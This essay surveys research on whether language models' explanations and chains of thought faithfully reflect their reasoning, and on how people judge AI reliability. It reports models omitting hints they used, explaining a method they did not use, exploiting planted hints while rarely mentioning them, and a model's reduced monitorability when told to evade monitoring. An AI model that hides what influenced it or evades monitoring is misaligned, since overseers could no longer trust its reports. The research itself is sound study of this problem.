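People also overestimate how well they can explain things outside their own minds. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as a zip, a flush toilet or a helicopter. They then wrote the fullest explanation they could and rated their understanding again. Their ratings started near the middle of the scale, fell after they tried to explain, and were lower still after a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

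Rozenblit and Keil called people's overconfidence in their understanding of how things work the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as capital cities, and for the plots of films. People notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they can picture a zip closing and mistake that for knowing how the teeth lock together. Asking people to write out an explanation is therefore a simple check on their confidence, because the gaps show when they try. It would do little for a speaker who can always produce a fluent explanation, with or without understanding.

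### Reporting the weights behind many choices

Researchers can test a person's self-knowledge if she makes many similar choices. Suppose she repeatedly chooses between two homes that differ in size, light and so on. With enough choices, a statistical model can estimate how much weight she gives each attribute, and the researcher can compare these weights with the ones she reports. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) developed such a test, the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*.

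*Worth the Weight* gave such a test to 436 people and several language models, using homes that varied on six attributes. GPT-4o's reported weights matched its choices significantly less well than people's did. Three newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people.

This is encouraging, but any well-read onlooker could guess how a model weighs the features of a home. If a model weighs them much as most people do, it can report its weights correctly by describing what most people want. Nisbett and Wilson raised this objection in 1977 about studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, whose reported weights partly matched their real ones. They suspected these experts were reciting rules learned in training, and asked for controls to rule this out.

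Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found a neat way to do so, which was to give the models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one type of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, was always choosing between condos. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute, and the character chose the option with the higher total

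score = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Take just two attributes, with a weight of +80 on natural light and −40 on ceiling height. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so this Macbeth takes the first although he dislikes high ceilings.

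The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights the models were using, which were close to the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). Finally, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, in separate conversations where the models couldn't see their earlier choices.

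| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained model after practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the control that Nisbett and Wilson wanted, and it shows that common sense barely helped. The trained models' reports partly matched their actual weights, but a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation. Practice raised the correlation to nearly the best figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80.

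Practice also improved the models' reports about choices for which they had received no artificial preferences, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights here were not assigned at random and another model could probably guess them too.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also teach it to describe itself that way, and Singh and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. A person who says she always chooses flats for their light may be right about her habits but wrong about why she chose one this morning. Such a report is useful to a user as long as the model is deciding in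 its usual way, and least useful when something unusual, like the order of the CVs, has changed the decision.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit exactly from the 6 and the 9. Together, these determine the sum. For example, if the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95.

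When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, and anyone could use it to check the answer, but Claude hadn't used it. Claude had learned to explain addition from text written by people, and had separately learned to do addition because doing so helped it predict the next token.

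Nisbett and Wilson's account fits this case closely, since the model gave the explanation that human culture supplies. But one sum in one small model can't show how common such mismatches are. Claude was also asked for its method only after it had answered. A model that writes out the carrying first and takes its answer from the written steps might actually be using that method.

### Planting a hint and looking for it

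Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They first ask a multiple-choice question without the hint and record the answer, say B. They then ask it again with the hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference. The faithfulness score is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

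Some switches to the hinted option would have happened without the hint, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option and 40 switch to one of the two other options. That is an average of 20 for each unhinted option, so about 20 of the 240 switches were probably chance and 220 were due to the hint. If 60 chains of thought mention the hint, the score is 60/220, or 27%, instead of 60/240, or 25%.

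Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early version of the test in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Such cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

Reasoning models do better, but they still often leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, which suggests that the models weren't leaving out the hint merely for brevity.

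The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, yet in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

A low score can have several causes. The hint may change the answer without the model representing it as a reason, as the word "ocean" apparently did for the students. Or the model may have information about the hint's influence but leave it out, perhaps because post-training favoured replies that sound like independent work. Plunkett and colleagues point out that such tests measure what models mention unprompted, whereas their own experiments measure what models can report when asked. The passers-by in the shop did not give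 position as a reason, either unprompted or when the researchers asked about it.

The score also covers only the cue that the researcher planted. A chain of thought that mentions the professor may still omit whatever else influenced the model's answer.

### When the model needs the reasoning

A common reply is that these hints are too easy. A model can take "the answer is C" straight from the prompt without writing anything, so its chain of thought can be commentary on an answer it already has. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to use what it writes to reach the answer. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended human reports on similar grounds in the 1980s. They trusted what people say while solving a problem far more than the explanations people give afterwards.

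Good evidence supports this reply. In 2025 METR ran a version of the hint test with clues that the models had to work out, some too complicated to use without written steps. When the models needed those steps, their chains of thought nearly always showed them using the clue. This may also be why Qwen3-4B openly corrected more of the inserted errors in harder mathematics than in word problems, since it could get past an error in an easy problem without writing the correction down.

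A model should be more likely to mention a hint when it needs written steps to get from the hint to the answer. One of Anthropic's results seems to contradict this, since both reasoning models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. But a hint is no harder to use when the question is hard, and it is more tempting because the model is less sure of the answer.

The difficulty of a problem for people doesn't show whether a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve it. Researchers can test this by cutting the chain of thought short or inserting a mistake, and seeing whether the answer changes. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023, the answers depended heavily on the text in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Larger models tended to depend on it less, presumably because they could do more of the reasoning without writing it out.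 A chain of thought that one model needs may therefore have no effect on a more capable model's answer.

Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a model has to write out a dozen multiplications to estimate the cost of a building project. Changing any of them would change the total, so the arithmetic is faithful. But the model may have chosen a price of $40 per square foot because the user mentioned the number 40 in passing, and the written steps would look the same if it had chosen that price for a good reason.

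## Judging reliability from outside when the reasoning cannot be read

Suppose a user asks a language model how many square tiles, 25 centimetres on each side, will cover a floor of 12 square metres, and the model answers 48. If its chain of thought is readable, she can find the line that gives each tile's area as 0.25 square metres. The correct area is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 square metres, so the floor needs 192 tiles. She may also find a doubt that the final answer leaves out, such as "I'm not sure I have the units right". Such remarks can be informative. Moran and Whiting's classifier used hedging words, among other features, to predict whether a model would succeed. If the user cannot read the reasoning, she has only the answer, and must either redo the calculation or decide whether to trust it.

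### How reasoning becomes unreadable

Much of a model's computation never becomes text. A model that answers "48" immediately has written no steps for anyone to check. If the user asks how it got the answer, the model composes an explanation afterwards, which may describe a method it didn't use. Claude did this when it explained how it had added 36 and 59.

A developer can also keep the chain of thought private or show users only a summary. The developer's staff can still find the wrong tile size, but the user can't. A summary such as "I divided the area of the floor by the area of a tile" would read the same whether the tile size was right or wrong. Independent researchers also can't check what the developer says about the model's reasoning.

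A model's reasoning is sometimes visible but hard to follow. Rewarding correct answers does not in itself encourage readable reasoning, so the reasoning may shrink to something like "12/.25, 48 ok", or use words with meanings particular to the model. A reader then can't easily tell whether the model abbreviated a step or skipped it.

Finally, a model can do more of its reasoning in internal states instead of words. An ordinary language model passes each token through its layers once, so for a longer calculation it has to write intermediate steps and read them back. A looped model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can carry out more steps without writing them down. There is then no hidden text for the developer to release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used this design in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Several safety experts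 told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing, usually by reading its chain of thought. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports reduced monitorability, though based largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

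If a model needs fewer written steps, the steps it does write may also become less trustworthy, because written steps seem to show the most about what influenced a model when it can't do the task without them.

### Whether readers find the errors

Readable reasoning only helps if someone notices what is wrong with it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people and six models. They used 400 scenes, each a picture with a short text, and chains of thought about whether the behaviour in the scene was morally acceptable. They left some chains intact and put one error into each of the others. An omission removed a step the argument needed, a contradiction made the chain conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail that wasn't in the scene. Each person read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

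| Inserted error | People who reported an error | Detection rates of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of the intact chains. If we treat those reports as false alarms, d′, the measure of skill from signal detection theory, is about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions.

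Omissions are harder to find because a reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas she can spot a contradiction by comparing two statements. People also often leave obvious things unsaid, so a reader may supply the missing step herself without asking whether it is true. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the steps they removed may have been too obvious to need stating, in which case a reader who reported no error wasn't being careless. But the difficulty matters in practice, because omissions were the most common error in the chains that the six models wrote without tampering.

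Repeated checks still miss many omissions. In a further test, a model checked 50 chains with contradictions and 50 with omissions, five times each. It found the contradictions every time but the omissions in only 28.4% of checks. If its misses had been independent, five checks would have caught about 81% of the omissions at least once (1 − 0.716⁵). They caught 42%, so the model kept missing many of the same ones.

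Describing the types of error in the prompt helped more. The model found 31% of omissions when given a general request to look for errors and 79% when the prompt described the types, with false alarms on 20% of intact chains in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the intact chains. Its d′ was about 1.3, compared with 1.6 for the prompt that described the types, so the extra detections came mostly from a greater readiness to report errors.

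People who missed an error in the model's chain of reasoning trusted the model about as much as people who had read an intact chain, averaging 3.12 and 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who reported the error averaged 1.99. It's unclear whether people trust a chain because they saw no error in it, or look less carefully when they already agree with its conclusion.

Confident wording seemed to make people less critical. They reported an error in 50% of chains with hedged wording and 41% of chains with words such as "definitely". These figures appear to include the intact chains, since the average for the flawed chains alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore come from people being less willing to report any error, including errors that weren't there. Moral judgments are also especially hard to assess because a reader can't check the verdict against an answer key, so she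 would have a better chance with the tile calculation.

### What people judge by instead

When people can't evaluate the reasoning in a reply, they rely on whatever else is in the reply. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people specialist multiple-choice and trivia questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, computed from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

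On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were. The size of this overestimate depends on which questions the researchers selected. They chose questions across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have overestimated them. The difference in AUROC still shows that the explanations did not convey some of the information the models had, because the models' confidence and people's estimates concerned the same answers.

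In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence.

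People responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most people lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they rejected its answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the one they rejected. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask somebody else.

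An explanation doesn't always make people more confident in the decisions they make with an AI's advice. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were about equally confident whether the AI gave no explanation or one of two kinds of explanation. They were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

People may also overlook refusals as a cue to reliability. If a model declines the questions it is least sure of, the answers it gives should be more reliable. But participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) didn't see an AI's answers as more confident when it had refused other questions.

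### Speed and reputation

People can also judge an answer's reliability by how it is delivered or by what they already believe about computers. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a human or artificial agent make a series of choices, such as which of two noisy images contained a striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100, and they gave higher ratings when the agent answered quickly.

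People's quick answers are more often right than their slow ones, so speed is a reasonable cue to a person's reliability. It is a less reliable cue for a chatbot, whose speed also depends on the length of its reply and how busy the developer's computers are. A reasoning model may even be slow because it is checking its work.

People also rated machines as more confident than humans who behaved the same way. In one experiment, researchers changed only whether they called the agent a person or a computer algorithm, and the average confidence rating was 48 for the person and 57 for the algorithm. The gap was only about 4 points when the agents judged which of two countries had the larger population, and there was no overall gap when they judged the emotions on people's faces. This suggests that people expect machines to be good at some tasks and infer confidence from that expectation.

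Colombatto and Fleming tested this explanation. People first watched one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54% right, with feedback after each choice. Both algorithms then got 65% right, but people no longer received feedback. They still rated the first algorithm as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). This wasn't unreasonable, because they had no sign that the algorithms' accuracy had changed. But it shows that an outdated impression of an algorithm's accuracy can persist when people get no feedback.

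In another experiment, people could change their choice after seeing an adviser's. They did so more often when the adviser was an algorithm than when it was a person, although the two were equally accurate.

### When advice replaces "I don't know"

People's readiness to believe an AI can also affect whether they answer a question at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

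In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for AI advice, which was always wrong, declined 3%. In another experiment, advice raised people's average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of questions they got right fell from 28% to 10%. Some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

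Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. The researchers offered some participants 10 cents for a right answer, charged 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining to answer. When they repeated these terms before every question, people with access to AI asked for advice less often and declined 8% of questions instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41%. In the earlier experiment, where the researchers stated the terms only once, people with AI got 17% of questions right and declined 2%, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without AI lost an average of 1.3 cents.

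Marcoccia and colleagues used wrong advice to separate reliance on AI from the benefits of good advice, but this limits what the results show about everyday use. With these payments, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and someone who has found chatbots reliable could reasonably expect their advice to be right more often than that. Leading models also got most of the film questions right when the researchers tried them, though all failed on the hardest. The experiments show that people often don't recognise a type of question on which an AI is unreliable, but not how often people would be better off declining to answer when the AI is usually right.

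Telling people to be suspicious of AI advice doesn't seem to help. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying shapes and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. According to TRR 318, the research centre where they work, urging participants to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it. General distrust leads people to reject good advice too, unless they can tell it from bad advice.

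### Judging another person

Another person's reasoning is also hidden. A patient can't see how her doctor reached a diagnosis, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest the doctor's own account may be wrong. But the patient usually has other evidence of the doctor's reliability.

Colleagues can judge a doctor's reliability from her track record. They may have seen how hundreds of her diagnoses turned out, and she will be much the same doctor next year. A language model's developer, however, can replace it within months, and the new version may fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. Colombatto and Fleming point out that people also reveal doubt through pauses, movements and tone of voice. A language model can write equally fluently whether its answer is well supported or a guess.

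The doctor is also accountable. She could lose her reputation or her licence over a bad mistake, which gives her a reason to check her work and admit doubt. A model has no career to protect, although its developer may suffer if it gives bad advice. But accountability may also make an adviser sound less sure than she should. The University of Zurich's *Deciding for others* describes a 2026 study by Sherry Dongqi Bao and colleagues in which being responsible for other people made participants less confident, although they were just as competent.

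Perhaps the biggest difference is that people's errors are more familiar. Someone who can describe the plot of *Bend It Like Beckham* scene by scene has probably watched it and may well remember the colour of the uniforms. A language model can learn the plot from text without ever encountering that detail. Marcoccia and colleagues chose their questions for this reason. A user who judges a model by what a knowledgeable person would know will be wrong about which facts it lacks.

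People normally give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, when moving halfway would be more accurate. This reluctance gives some protection against bad advice. The participants in the film experiments showed little reluctance, though many may have had no opinion of their own.

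### What can replace reading

A user who can't read a model's reasoning can still look at how often it has been right. If a model has an error rate e, the chance that it gets n independent questions right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for small error rates,

e ≈ 3/n

300 correct answers in a row are good evidence that a model's error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 correct answers in a row. A record like this is only useful if the new questions resemble the old ones, so a perfect record on film plots would be little help in judging answers about costumes. The record also has to come from the same version of the model.

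Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals and no answer key. The user could notice a problem this way if the model sometimes answered 192 instead of 48, but not if it made the same mistake every time.

An independent check can catch a consistent error. For example, someone who keeps miscalculating how many square tiles a floor needs could lay four in a row, see that they span one metre, and work out that each square metre needs 16. Asking a second model is easier but less independent, because it may share the first one's errors. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose that on 10% of the questions both have learned the same wrong answer, while their other errors remain independent. Each is still right 80% of the time,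 but when they agree they are right only 87% of the time. Many questions, such as moral judgments or long-range forecasts, have no quick independent check.

Probes of a model's internal activity don't depend on written reasoning, so they could still work on a model that reasons in internal states. A probe might show that "48" is probably wrong even if the model wrote nothing else. But usually only the developer of a commercial model can use one, and the results of Yax and colleagues suggest that on unfamiliar topics a probe could miss the same consistent errors that repeated sampling misses. A probability from a probe also doesn't identify the faulty step, so a user who knew to doubt the 48 tiles would still have to find out that the model had the size of a tile wrong.
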